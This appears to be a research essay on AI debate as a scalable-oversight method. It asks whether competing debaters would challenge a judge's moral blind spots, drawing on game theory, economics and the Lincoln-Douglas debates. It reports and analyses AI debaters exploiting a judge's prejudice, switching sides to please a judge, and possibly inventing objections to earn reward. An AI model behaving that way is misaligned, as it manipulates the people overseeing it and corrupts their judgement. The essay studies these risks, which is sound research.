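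More generally, suppose a mistaken belief adds *b*<sub>A</sub> points to Alice's answer and *b*<sub>B</sub> points to Bob's. If either debater corrects the judge's belief, Alice's lead changes by *b*<sub>B</sub> − *b*<sub>A</sub>. A debater can gain from correcting a mistake only to the extent that it favours one answer over the other. The part of the mistake that affects both answers equally doesn't change who wins, even if its consequences are terrible.

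The grant is arguably worse for the enslaved than the loan, because it uses up public money that Parliament could have paid them, while a loan is repaid. Alice might therefore gain a little by bringing them up. That would be reason enough if doing so had no downside, but she can make only a few short statements, and anything she says about the enslaved leaves less room to discuss the slaveholders' weak claim, which is worth three points to her. She may also annoy a judge who thinks the question is irrelevant. So she may do better not to mention the enslaved, even if the two plans aren't equally bad for them.

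People did object in the actual controversy. Elizabeth Heyrick, a campaigner from Leicester, had argued in her pamphlet *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition* (1824) that if anyone deserved compensation, the enslaved should receive it first. Some abolitionists opposed any payment to the slaveholders, while others accepted it to get the law passed. Heyrick could object because nobody had asked her to defend either the loan or the grant, so she lost no reward by attacking both. An AI debater rewarded for defending one of them might have no reason to raise her objection, even if it could recite her pamphlet.

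Adding a third plan, under which Parliament pays the enslaved, would give the debater defending it a strong reason to cite Heyrick. But in an open debate, the debaters choose which answers to defend. If the judge finds the third plan absurd and picks it only 10% of the time, a debater who wants to win will choose the loan or the grant. A wider set of answers allows a debater to challenge the judge's prejudice, but the debater has reason to do so only if the judge is willing to listen.

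### When the judge will not give up a one-sided bias

The investor's distrust of Northerners hurts only Alice, whose plantation has an owner from Boston, so Bob won't bring it up.

Suppose Alice wins 30% of the time if she ignores the prejudice and talks about soil. If she challenges it and succeeds, her chance rises to 70%. If she fails, the investor resents the accusation and her chance drops to 20%. Let *q* be the probability that the challenge succeeds. Alice should make it only if

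0.7*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) > 0.3,

which means that *q* has to be more than 20%. If she has a 10% chance of success, for instance, challenging the prejudice lowers her overall chance of winning from 30% to 25%. At 40%, it raises her chance to 40%.

Alice may therefore stay silent about a prejudice that makes her lose most of her debates. If the investor doesn't notice his distrust himself, it is then a shared blind spot as defined earlier, because Bob benefits from it and Alice does better to put up with it than to fight it. The same prejudice would not be a shared blind spot if the investor were a little more open to correction. So it is hard to tell from the content of a bias alone whether a debate will expose it.

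To see what else matters, let *s* be Alice's chance if she stays silent, *w* her chance after a successful challenge and *f* her chance after a failed one. A challenge pays when

*q* > (*s* − *f*) / (*w* − *f*).

If a failed challenge does her no harm, *f* equals *s* and any chance of success is worth taking. If failure leaves her with only a 5% chance of winning, she needs *q* to be above 38%. If the bias is milder, so that she already wins 45% of the time by staying silent, she needs *q* to be above 50%. Severe biases therefore give debaters more reason to object than mild ones do, because a debater who is going to lose anyway risks less by offending the judge than one who is only slightly behind. But a judge may also hold a severe bias more firmly.

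Alice may not know what kind of judge she has. Suppose half of all judges would accept her challenge 30% of the time and the other half only 5% of the time. If she can't tell them apart, her average chance of success is 17.5%, which is below the 20% she needs. She will then stay silent in front of every judge, including the half worth challenging. Training on a large pool of judges could teach debaters to stay silent in the same way, even if many of those judges were open to a challenge.

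The way the judge awards points also affects whether a debater has reason to expose the judge's prejudice. Irving and colleagues observe that a Go player who is behind will often start a risky fight, because losing by a lot is no worse than losing by a little. For a debater facing a hostile judge, challenging his prejudice is a similar gamble. Irving and colleagues worry that losing debaters might also gamble on lies, so they suggest that the judge could give Alice a score between −1 and 1, and Bob the negative of that score. A bad defeat would then score lower than a narrow one.

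But this would also make honest challenges more expensive. Suppose Alice can expect a score of −0.2 if she stays silent, 0.2 if her challenge succeeds and −0.8 if it fails. She now needs a success rate above 60%, because

0.2*q* − 0.8(1 − *q*) > −0.2

only when *q* > 0.6. A scoring rule that discourages reckless lying could therefore discourage debaters from telling the judge something he doesn't want to hear.

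### When both debaters appeal to the prejudice

So far, Alice has only had to decide whether to challenge a prejudice. She might also use it. If the investor distrusts Northerners, she could suggest that Bob's seller has a business partner in New York. In a third situation, both debaters can appeal to the same prejudice equally well, and each chooses between three moves:

- *Evidence*: discuss only the merits of the two answers.
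- *Appeal*: connect one's own answer with the judge's prejudice, or the opponent's answer with something he dislikes.
- *Challenge*: argue that the judge should give up the prejudice.

The table gives the probability, averaged over many questions, that a debater who makes the move on the left beats an opponent who makes the move at the top. Each debater is equally likely to have the better answer.

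| | Against evidence | Against appeal | Against challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | 50% | 35% | 55% |
| **Appeal** | 65% | 50% | 60% |
| **Challenge** | 45% | 40% | 50% |

In this example, a challenge does slightly worse than plain evidence because it takes up space and may irritate the judge. An appeal gives the highest chance of winning in every column, so it is the best move whatever the opponent does. Two well-trained debaters will both appeal to the prejudice, and each will win half the time. If Alice alone switches, her chance of winning falls to 35% with evidence or 40% with a challenge.

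Both debaters can stay silent about the judge's prejudice even though the debate is zero-sum. Bob's appeal to that prejudice hurts Alice, but her best response is to make an appeal of her own.

Equally strong appeals to the judge's prejudice can sometimes cancel out and leave the evidence to decide the debate, but they also use up the debaters' limited words and the judge's attention. Suppose each debater has the better answer half the time, and the debater with the better answer wins 70% of the time when both stick to evidence but only 55% when both appeal to the prejudice. The judge would then pick the worse answer in 45% of debates instead of 30%. Each debater would still win 50% overall, so the harm would not be visible in their win rates. In an open debate, the debaters would also learn to pick answers that are easy to connect with the prejudice, even when better answers are available.

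A more open judge could change the outcome. If a challenge beat an appeal 55% to 45% and the other numbers stayed the same, no move would always be best. Appeal would beat evidence, evidence would beat challenge and challenge would beat appeal, as in rock-paper-scissors. A debater who always made the same move would lose to an opponent who anticipated it.

In equilibrium, each debater appeals 20% of the time, uses evidence 20% of the time and challenges 60% of the time. Against an opponent who plays this mix, a debater who uses only evidence wins

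0.2 × 35% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.6 × 55% = 50%

of the time, and the other two moves give the same result, so nobody can do better by changing. At least one debater challenges the prejudice in 1 − 0.4<sup>2</sup> = 84% of debates. An appeal goes unchallenged in only 12%, and both debaters stick to evidence in the remaining 4%.

The change from silence to frequent challenges is abrupt. As long as a challenge wins less than half the time against an appeal, neither debater challenges. If it wins 51% of the time, the equilibrium share of challenges jumps from zero to about 71%. Real debaters would not follow the equilibrium exactly, and judges differ, so the change would probably be smoother. But the example suggests that making a judge slightly more open to criticism could have a large effect if she is near the threshold, and none if she is far below it.

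The model also has the debaters choose their moves at the same time, but in an actual debate, Bob can hear Alice's appeal before he replies. With the original numbers, hearing it first makes no difference, because an appeal is his best reply to anything she does. With the more open judge, he would answer her appeal with a challenge and win 55% of the time.

A reader of Buhl and colleagues' safety case found it hard to believe that two superhuman debaters would end up conveying subtle truths, and thought a "manipulation tug-of-war on the judge" more likely. One author replied that they were also unsure, but hoped recursive debate would make honesty more likely to win. In recursive debate, the two sides keep narrowing their dispute to smaller claims, so a debater can lose over a single inconsistency or manipulative tactic and can't bury it among many other statements.

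Narrowing the dispute should help against tactics the judge would reject once he saw them clearly. For example, if Alice's hint about New York rests on a false claim about the seller's business partner, Bob can isolate the claim and show that it is false. If the claim is true, the dispute narrows to whether having a partner in New York should count against a seller. The investor thinks it should, so the narrowing only helps Alice make her point.

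### Whether a better debater could change the judge's mind

A highly capable debater may do better than these numbers suggest. It could raise a challenge's success rate with the investor above 20%, or make challenges beat appeals in the three-move game. Perhaps a sufficiently skilled AI system could talk any judge out of any prejudice, in which case debates would become more reliable as debaters improved.

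This reply doesn't work when every answer contains the prejudice. Even a debater skilled enough to convert the member of Parliament with a single sentence would have no motive to do so, because the member's new concern for the enslaved would count equally against the loan and the grant.

In the other situations, self-play also improves both debaters. As Alice learns to show the investor that his distrust of Northerners is unfair, Bob learns to make it look like ordinary prudence. The outcome depends on whether greater skill strengthens a challenge to the prejudice more than an appeal to it, and the appeal has the advantage that the judge already agrees with it.

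Wei Dai raised a related doubt in a discussion of Buhl and colleagues' safety case. He worries that people easily accept wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. He cites the split between analytic and continental philosophy, and academic philosophers who disagree strongly and confidently but rarely change their minds. He hopes that humanity makes philosophical progress over time if left to itself, but he considers the process fragile and very slow, and doubts that it could withstand much pressure from systems optimising for something else. A debate that lasts a few minutes gives a judge little time to rethink a view she has held all her life.

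Irving, who now works on debate at UK AISI, was more optimistic. He compared our philosophical theories to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works well within certain limits, and pointed out that those limits started to show long before physicists had a better theory. Similarly, debaters might be able to show the judge that her current theory doesn't settle the question, even if they can't teach her the correct one. She could then decline to answer. Wei Dai doubted that we know the limits of our philosophical theories, and thought that an AI system using Newtonian physics in place of human judgment would do badly on questions about physics, especially if it had adversaries.

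Irving's suggestion would make a challenge easier, because the judge would have to concede less. The member of Parliament might refuse to believe that property rights are a mistake, but admit that he formed his ideas about compensation without considering what happens when the property is a person. But a debater still needs a reason to raise this point, and raising it will help neither debater if the judge can choose only between the loan and the grant.

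Suppose a future debater overcomes these difficulties and can change any judge's mind. A debater who can talk an investor out of supporting slavery could use the same skill to talk an abolitionist into supporting it. If Alice is defending a plan that depends on forced labour and the judge objects to forced labour, she gains by removing his objection. Her reward is the same whether the value he gives up was a prejudice or a sound principle.

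How much harm this would do depends partly on how many of the judge's values are sound. Suppose a judge has ten moral views, of which eight are sound and two are prejudices. If debaters attack all ten and succeed 60% of the time, whether or not the view is sound, she loses on average 1.2 prejudices and 4.8 sound values. If attacks on sound values succeed only 10% of the time, she loses on average 1.2 prejudices and 0.8 sound values, which is an improvement if all ten views matter equally. In this example, debaters must be more than four times as likely to succeed against a prejudice as against a sound value for the attacks to do more good than harm. This ratio has to be higher if a larger share of the judge's views are sound.

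A defender of debate has good reason to expect some difference between the two rates. When Alice attacks a sound principle that supports Bob's answer, Bob gains by defending it, and he may have better arguments. This is the zero-sum objection again, and it is a good one here. But Bob has the same incentive to defend a prejudice that supports his answer. The opponent therefore protects the judge's sound values only if good moral arguments are more persuasive than bad ones, at least when both sides argue competently.

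True claims had such an advantage with the photograph of the cat because the debaters could reveal a pixel, but they can't settle whether a moral principle is sound that way. Another participant in the discussion of Buhl and colleagues' safety case argues that ethics has no ground truth, and that people have to choose subjectively by weighing their intuitions against each other. If he is right, good moral arguments can't have the advantage that an honest description of a photograph gets from being true. A moral realist could answer that moral truths exist and that careful people are more likely to recognise them, but would still need to show that this holds for a particular judge listening to two expert persuaders.

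*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* also raises the problem that AI systems may use arguments that people can't evaluate. A judge might find no flaw in an argument against one of her values and still be right to keep it. Ordinarily, she could rely on her sense that something was wrong. Wei Dai describes intuition and explicit reasoning as safety checks on each other, because people feel confused when the two disagree. A reader suggested to him that reflection is the more dangerous of the two, because a grand theory of society might imply that someone should kill a whole class of people when his gut feeling is that he shouldn't. Wei Dai replied that gut feelings are reliable only in familiar situations. He also pointed out that intuition and reasoning can go wrong in the same direction, as when people look for arguments for what they already want to believe.

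A prejudiced judge's intuitions usually agree with his reasons. The investor's intuitions and reasons both support accepting slavery, so he feels no confusion that a debater could point to. A judge with a sound value under attack is better placed, because she may still feel that the argument is wrong even when she can't answer it. But if she learns to trust that feeling, she will also use it to dismiss challenges to her prejudices, and the feeling may be the same to her in both cases.

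Wei Dai sees a similar imbalance between manipulating people and protecting them. It is easy to measure whether someone has adopted a new value, so an AI system can learn by trial and error to change people's values. Training a system to protect people is much harder, because nobody knows how to draw a clear line between manipulation and useful discussion. Debate training has a mild form of this problem. The developer can easily count how often a debater changes the judge's mind, but can't tell how often the change was for the better without knowing which of the judge's values were prejudices.

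## Rival sellers, newspapers and candidates who leave an audience's error alone

Long before anyone proposed AI debate, economists asked whether people who compete to influence a decision will tell the decision-maker what she needs to know. They found that competition brings out all the relevant information under some conditions, but that in some markets rivals have good reason not to correct a customer's mistake.

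### When opposed interests are enough

The most encouraging result comes from *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986). People in its model can hide facts from a decision-maker but can't fake them, because she can verify whatever they show her.

A shrewd decision-maker may not even need competition to learn the truth. Suppose a man selling a used car can show the buyer its service record. If he doesn't, she assumes the record is terrible. A seller with a good record will therefore show it, and so will one with a mediocre record, since she would otherwise assume it was terrible. But this works only if she knows that service records exist and understands what the seller wants.

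Milgrom and Roberts find that competition can make up for a decision-maker's lack of this knowledge if the competitors' interests are opposed enough, as they are in a zero-sum debate. Suppose the investor leans towards Bob's plantation but would choose Alice's if he knew every fact about both. Alice is about to lose and has facts that would change his mind, so she shows them to him. Bob would do the same if the positions were reversed. The investor doesn't have to be suspicious or know which questions to ask. According to Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* (2011), such results require that, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants it known.

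AI debaters can lie as well as hide things, so a judge who can't check their claims may hear two conflicting accounts and believe the wrong one. Even if they could only tell the truth, the debate would lead the investor to the verdict he would reach with all the facts and his present values, which is to buy the better plantation. Neither debater wants him to know a truth that counts equally against both, such as the wrongness of slavery, so the condition fails for that truth. Where interests are less directly opposed, Milgrom and Roberts find that competition works only when combined with sophisticated scepticism. A judge with a moral blind spot is unlikely to be sceptical about the view she doesn't notice.

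What each competitor can talk about also matters. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of working well for a given patient. Half the patients buy whichever drug looks better, however poor its chances. The other half buy a drug only if it is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can publish test results that tell every patient whether its own drug will work. The table gives the share of all patients who then buy from a company.

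| | Rival stays silent | Rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Company stays silent** | 25% | 40% |
| **Company publishes** | 20% | 34% |

Silence is better for a company whatever its rival does, so neither publishes, although both would sell more if both did.

Publishing brings in patients who would otherwise buy nothing, so this game isn't zero-sum. But making it zero-sum wouldn't help. If we count only the patients who always buy one of the drugs, a company that publishes alone gets 20% of them instead of half, because its rival gets everyone who learns that the published drug won't work.

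The outcome changes if each company can also test the other's drug. A company that publishes only its rival's results raises its share of these patients from 50% to 80%, so both have reason to do it. In AI debate, Bob can likewise criticise Alice's answer, not just praise his own. Being able to criticise the other answer helps when only one answer has the fault. If both companies had tested their drugs on prisoners without consent, and patients would think equally badly of each if they knew, neither company would gain by telling them.

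Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that nobody can drown out what others reveal. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the length of Bob's critiques because he could win by writing more. The companies in the model act at the same time, whereas debaters take turns. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that when people take turns, someone may withhold a fact he would like known because mentioning it would provoke others to reveal something worse.

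### Teaching customers without winning them

Customers often overlook part of what a product costs. Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (2006) cites a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they had known the cost of printing when they bought the machine. Ink can cost ten times as much as the printer over the printer's life. The economist Carl Shapiro had argued that competition should end this, because a manufacturer could explain the true cost, offer a better deal and win the customers it had informed.

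Gabaix and Laibson use a hotel example to show why this may not happen. A room costs Hilton $100 to supply. Guests don't think about extras such as parking and telephone calls when they book, but they end up spending $20 on them. We can assume the extras cost Hilton nothing. Competition pushes Hilton to advertise the room at $80, so it takes in $100 per guest, which just covers its costs.

A second chain, Transparent, considers charging $100 for a room with free extras and warning everyone about Hilton's extras. Suppose that every guest hears and understands the warning, and that a guest who knows about Hilton's extras can avoid them with $10 worth of inconvenience, for example by taking a taxi instead of parking a car.

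| | Room | Extras or inconvenience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware guest at Hilton | $80 | $20 | $100 |
| Informed guest at Hilton | $80 | $10 | $90 |
| Informed guest at Transparent | $100 | $0 | $100 |

The informed guest stays at Hilton, which loses $20 on her. Transparent has taught her to save money but has not gained a customer. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Transparent therefore has no reason to run the campaign, even if advertising is free.

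The result depends on how many people make the mistake. Let *α* be the share of guests who don't think about extras. Hilton earns an average of 20*α* dollars per guest from extras, so competition pushes the price of a room down to 100 − 20*α*. An informed guest prefers Hilton if

(100 − 20*α*) + 10 < 100,

which means that *α* has to be more than one half. If 75% of guests are unaware, the room costs $85 and an informed guest gives up $95 in total, which still beats Transparent's $100. If only 40% are unaware, the room costs $92, her total is $102, and Transparent would win her by explaining the extras. Competition therefore corrects the mistake when it is fairly rare and leaves it alone when most customers make it.

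Transparent resembles a debater who tells the member of Parliament that the enslaved are owed payment. Each could correct the audience but would gain nothing by it, though for different reasons. The informed guest stays at Hilton because other guests' mistakes pay for her cheap room. A debate has no prices, so no similar benefit draws a corrected judge back to Bob. Rival hotels also have less reason to expose each other than debaters do, because debate is zero-sum, while Transparent gains nothing when Hilton loses money. The hotel example gives little reason to expect silence about an error that favours one answer, such as the investor's distrust of Northerners. It is closer to the debate over compensation, where correcting the judge doesn't change either debater's chance of winning.

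Hotel guests are in some respects better placed than a judge, because a new hotel can open whenever its owner sees a profit in honesty. In this example, that would happen if fewer than half of guests were unaware. Outsiders can't enter a debate in this way, so none of them can offer the member of Parliament a plan that compensates the enslaved unless the answer set allows one.

Hotel guests also get a bill at the end of their stay. Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that bank customers pay less in hidden fees the longer they have held their accounts, which suggests that people learn from paying them. They expect firms to keep inventing new fees, but each fee tends to become better known. The investor's mistake about slavery may never hurt him, because it harms the people he enslaves instead. He could own plantations for decades and see nothing in his profits to make him doubt his right to them.

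A guest is also easy to correct. Once someone tells her about the parking charge, she believes them and wants to avoid the charge. The hotels stay silent even though she would be grateful to know. A judge may resent a debater who tells her that she is prejudiced, which would give debaters an additional reason to stay silent that the hotels don't have.

### Writing for readers who agree with each other

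Newspaper readers may also not welcome correction. *The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) models readers who enjoy stories that fit what they already believe. Newspapers can please them by slanting the news, which means choosing which true details to report.

Mullainathan and Shleifer imagine that unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3% and two newspapers report it without printing anything false. One runs the headline "Recession Fears Grow", quotes a critic of the government and prints a photograph of people queuing for benefits. The other runs the headline "Turnaround in Sight" and quotes a cheerful stock market strategist.

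Readers in the model dislike contradiction, but they also dislike blatant slant. Suppose the data show *d*, readers believe *b*, and a newspaper reports *n*. A reader's enjoyment falls by

*c*(*n* − *d*)<sup>2</sup> + *k*(*n* − *b*)<sup>2</sup>,

where *c* is how much she minds slant and *k* how much she minds contradiction. The report that she likes best is

*n* = (*cd* + *kb*) / (*c* + *k*),

a compromise between the data and her belief. For example, suppose the evidence gives a foreign government 6 out of 10 for honesty, but all readers believe it deserves 2. If they mind slant and contradiction equally, a newspaper with no competitors reports 4.

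If a second newspaper opens, it also reports 4, because readers like 4 best. The two papers compete by cutting their prices rather than by reporting 5 or 6. Adding more papers doesn't change this, so competition makes the news cheaper but no more accurate. Mullainathan and Shleifer expect this on subjects where most readers agree, such as the faults of a foreign country or the prosecution of a disliked group.

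When readers disagree, competing newspapers divide them up. Suppose readers' beliefs are evenly spread between −1 and 1. A single newspaper that wants to sell to all of them slants towards 0. Two competing newspapers slant towards −1.5 and 1.5, which are more extreme than any reader's beliefs. They move apart because the more a reader dislikes one paper, the more he will pay for the other. Debaters don't charge the judge for their arguments, so this part of the model is no reason to expect them to become more extreme than she is.

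The average reader is worse informed with two such papers than with one. But someone who reads both, whom Mullainathan and Shleifer call the conscientious reader, can be much better informed. If one paper leaves out the bad news and the other leaves out the good news, she gets both. Reading two papers helps her only if they slant in opposite directions. When both write for people who share the same belief, they leave out the same facts, and she learns nothing new from the second.

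Like the conscientious reader, a debate judge hears from both sides, so if Alice hides a fact that hurts her own answer, Bob can supply it. But neither debater wants to contradict a belief the judge holds dear, which puts her in the same position as the reader of two like-minded papers. In the plantation debate, the investor will probably learn about poor soil and bad roads, because each fact helps one side. He may not learn how the overseers on both plantations treat people who work too slowly.

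William Lloyd Garrison's newspaper *The Liberator* attacked slavery from 1831, although most white Americans were hostile to its message. It survived because it found subscribers who wanted to read it, many of them free Black Americans. An AI debater facing a prejudiced judge can't look for a more receptive audience, because it doesn't choose its judge. The developer could use judges with different beliefs, but whether that would correct a prejudice depends on how many of the judges share it and how the developer combines their verdicts.

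Debaters have one advantage over the newspapers in this model because they can answer each other. If Alice leaves out an inconvenient fact, Bob can mention it and ask the judge why Alice didn't. That should help with any omission the judge would object to.

The model's pessimistic conclusion also depends on what readers want. Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro have studied readers who care only about accuracy but trust a newspaper more if it agrees with what they already believe. Such readers can still push newspapers towards telling them what they expect to hear, but when the truth comes out later, they learn which paper was right, and competition can improve the news. A judge who sincerely wants the right answer may be more like these readers. She would soon find out whom to trust on a question about tomorrow's unemployment figures, but she would have no such check on a question about what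 one person owes another.

### Two candidates for one seat

In 1858, Senator Stephen Douglas of Illinois, a Democrat, defended his seat against Abraham Lincoln, a Republican. They held seven debates, mainly about whether slavery should spread into the western territories. Douglas wanted the white settlers of each territory to decide, while Lincoln wanted to keep slavery out. Only white men could vote in Illinois, and state legislatures still chose senators, so each man was asking these voters to elect his party's candidates to the legislature.

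Douglas appealed to their racial prejudice from the start. In the first debate, at Ottawa on August 21, he said that Lincoln wanted to make Illinois "a free Negro colony", according to a summary in RallyPoint's *First Debate Ottawa Illinois*. Lincoln had to decide whether to challenge the prejudice or to deny that his views conflicted with it.

Four weeks later, at Charleston, Lincoln denied it. People in the area knew and liked him, but most opposed him politically, according to a passage quoted on Mr. Lincoln and Freedom's *Charleston, Coles County, September 18, 1858*. In a speech reproduced in St. Olaf College's *Excerpts from the Lincoln-Douglas Debates of 1858*, he told them that he had never favoured "the social and political equality of the white and black races". He also said he opposed letting Black people vote, sit on juries, hold office or marry white people.

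Lincoln looks much like a debater who leaves a one-sided bias alone because challenging it would hurt him too much. The prejudice helped Douglas, so Lincoln would have gained by talking voters out of it. But he apparently had little hope of doing that in Charleston, and he may not have wanted to.

But Lincoln did challenge part of the prejudice. At Ottawa, he said that Black people were entitled to all the natural rights listed in the Declaration of Independence. He said that a Black man might not be his equal in every respect but was "my equal and the equal of Judge Douglas" in the right to eat the bread that his own hand earned. Douglas maintained that the Declaration referred only to white men. Lincoln also called slavery a moral wrong throughout the campaign and wanted the public to believe that it was "in the course of ultimate extinction", as he put it in his "house divided" speech.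 Even at Charleston, he added that giving white people the superior position didn't mean denying Black people everything.

Lincoln needed to establish that Black people had a natural right to liberty, because that right made it hard to defend letting white settlers vote on slavery. He could oppose the spread of slavery without arguing that Black people should have the vote, and he conceded that point. Alice does something similar in the debate over compensation when she attacks the slaveholders' claim but doesn't mention the enslaved.

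In the last debate, at Alton, Lincoln also argued that the territories should stay free of slavery partly so that white people from all over the world could find new homes there. A voter who didn't care about enslaved people could accept that argument.

Competition did expose one of Lincoln's inconsistencies, as debate is meant to. In Chicago that July, Lincoln had urged his listeners to stop quibbling about which races were inferior. At Galesburg in October, Douglas read from that speech and from the one at Charleston, and accused Lincoln of changing his principles to suit each part of the state. But Douglas wanted voters to think Lincoln was two-faced and secretly believed in racial equality, so he had no reason to tell them that the Chicago speech was the better of the two.

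The Democrats kept their majority in the legislature and sent Douglas back to the Senate. We can't tell whether Lincoln's disclaimer won or lost him votes, because voters were choosing among local candidates and had other reasons to prefer one party. The campaign does show that two capable opponents competing for a single seat, with hours to speak and every opportunity to reply, could argue fiercely about one part of an audience's moral error while both deferred to another. One campaign can't show how often candidates challenge a prejudice.

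The candidates could gain more than the seat. Newspapers reprinted the speeches, and Lincoln later published an edited version that was popular throughout the North and, according to Constituting America's *Seventh Lincoln-Douglas Debate*, helped him become president. Teaching American History's *Lincoln-Douglas Debates* describes him as a national antislavery leader after his defeat. His attacks on slavery could therefore help him even if they lost him votes in Illinois, because readers in other states would also vote for the next president. An AI debater in the standard game has one judge and gets one reward. If it attacks a prejudice and loses, training makes it less likely to try again, even if another audience would have admired the speech.

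## Debaters who exploit a prejudice and debaters who share it

When Lincoln told the crowd at Charleston that he had never favoured racial equality, he may have been hiding his real opinion to win votes, or he may have meant it. The voters heard the same speech either way. Suppose an abolitionist newspaper had offered him a large sum to argue that Black people should have the vote. The money might have persuaded him to state his real opinion if he had been hiding it, but if he had meant what he said, he might have had little to write.

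An AI debater can stay silent about a judge's prejudice either to exploit it or because it shares it. Alice exploits the investor's acceptance of slavery if she praises the overseer to help her win but would call slavery wrong when asked outside the debate. She shares his error if she would accept slavery outside the debate too. It is unclear whether AI models have beliefs in the way people do, so a model's "view" here means the answer it gives consistently when it has nothing to gain from a different one.

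The difference matters to a developer who wants to give debaters extra reward for objecting to the judge's moral mistakes. The reward can change a debater's incentives, but it can't supply an objection that the debater is unable to think of. Suppose a judge makes a moral mistake in each of 100 debates. A debater that recognises 90 of the mistakes but mentions none could raise 90 objections if the reward were large enough. A debater that recognises only ten could raise only ten genuine objections, and may invent others to collect the reward.

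Many debaters may be somewhere in between. A debater can know an objection without accepting it, just as an atheist can explain the arguments for God. Rewarding such a debater for raising the objection could work, since debaters often have to defend answers they wouldn't give themselves. But it may know dozens of objections and have room for only one, and it could easily leave out the right one because that objection seems weak to it.

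### Choosing the judge's side

The most direct evidence that AI debaters exploit a judge's views comes from an experiment in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) on 300 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist realises that the military will probably use her invention for mass destruction and has to decide whether to keep working on it.

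The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers put each question to four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) five times and took the most common answer as the model's view. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145.
2. They told a model that it was about to debate the question and had to convince the judge. They described the judge as someone likely to disagree with the model's view, and asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, a model that had put duty above retribution might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilantes.
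3. The models debated each other, with three turns each of about 200 words. They also acted as lone consultants.

The models often abandoned their own view for the side that the judge seemed to favour. They rarely switched when asked the same question without a description of the judge. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.0001) in both debate and consultancy. Having an opponent did not reliably keep a model to its own view. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched less often when they would face an opponent, but the two OpenAI models switched more often.

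This is exploiting in the sense defined above, because the models gave one answer when they had no vote to win and another when they were trying to win a particular judge's vote. But the prompt told them their goal was to convince the judge, so they may only have been following instructions. The judge's supposed view also wasn't always a prejudice, and a model that gave up its own view may sometimes have moved to a better one.

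Carro and colleagues also found that all four models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. They measured this with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their games. In debates where the two sides took turns, o3 was about 100 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 overall, but the two were nearly level when each argued for its own view. Claude was much less persuasive when it had to argue against its own view.

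Switching sides can still be a good strategy. Suppose defending the side the judge favours raises a debater's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, and arguing against its own view lowers it by five. A debater that switches then gains ten points overall. The experiment couldn't measure the first effect, because the vindictive judge that the debaters had been told about and were trying to please didn't exist. The actual judge was another AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the researchers instructed to be objective.

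### Whether honesty made the difference

Carro and colleagues read their second finding as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If debaters argue best for what they consider true, then debate favours sincere debaters even on moral questions, and a debater that exploits a prejudice it doesn't share will argue less well.

But the judge may have agreed with the debaters. In the debates where both sides spoke simultaneously, each pair of models swapped sides, so a judge who responded only to the debaters' skill would have picked each answer about half the time. Instead, the judge picked the same answer in 84.5% of the debates on a given question. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior views were a major cause. Some answers may also have been easier to defend regardless of the judge's views. For example, one question was whether a personal trainer should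 claim qualifications he doesn't have.

The four debaters also tended to resolve moral conflicts the same way. For example, they put obeying the law above keeping a promise. If all four hold the same view on a question, whichever one defends that view counts as sincere. When the judge shares the view, the "sincere" debater will usually win, even if sincerity doesn't improve its arguments.

*Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, by Zahraei, Wang and colleagues, makes this explanation more plausible. The researchers found that AI judges scored a bare assertion higher than a well-made argument against it when the assertion matched views the judges had acquired in training. This happened even when the researchers told the judges to rate only the rhetoric.

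Carro and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5-chat, to compare arguments that a debater had made for and against its own view. GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against that view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. If the insincere arguments were better but lost more often, this too suggests that something other than their quality may have decided the debates. Carro and colleagues instead suggest that lying takes more effort and leads to more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they are unsure whether this applies to AI.

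To separate the two explanations, experimenters would need judges who disagree with the debaters. If debaters still did better when arguing for their own view, sincerity would be the more likely cause. Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that their way of measuring a model's views is weak and that the judge was nearly as capable as the debaters. They didn't train the debaters, and their questions have no answer key, so we can't tell from the experiment how often the judge was right.

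### When debaters may choose their answers

The models that switched sides could do so because they were allowed to choose. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger argued that a developer can let even an untrustworthy AI system choose its answer, provided that training makes its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. This approach is promising if the truth is usually the easiest thing to argue for, but a prejudiced judge may be most convinced by the answer that suits the prejudice.

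*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested open debate on nine sets of questions with known answers. The judge was slightly worse in open debate than in open consultancy at accepting the first debater's answer when it was right, but much better at rejecting it when it was wrong. In open consultancy, a wrong answer convinced the judge as easily as a right one. So on factual questions, it helped to have someone defend the other answer.

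In these experiments, however, the first debater defended the answer the model gave when asked directly, not one chosen to please the judge. The researchers did not test debates in which both debaters could choose the same answer. They also didn't train the debaters, so the debaters couldn't learn from rewards which answers the judge preferred.

If both debaters can choose which answer to defend, they may choose the same one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the judge's prejudice favours the wrong one. When the debaters defend different answers, the one defending the wrong answer wins 55% of the time. When they defend the same answer, each wins half the time. Switching from the right answer to the wrong one therefore raises a debater's chance of winning from 50% to 55% if the opponent defends the right answer, and from 45% to 50% if the opponent defends the wrong one. Two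 debaters who care only about winning would therefore both defend the wrong answer.

| | Bob defends the wrong answer | Bob defends the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice defends the wrong answer** | 50% | 55% |
| **Alice defends the right answer** | 45% | 50% |

Alice and Bob each do better by defending the wrong answer, whatever the other does, so both will defend it and the judge will accept it every time. If the developer had made them defend different answers, the judge would have picked the right one in 45% of debates.

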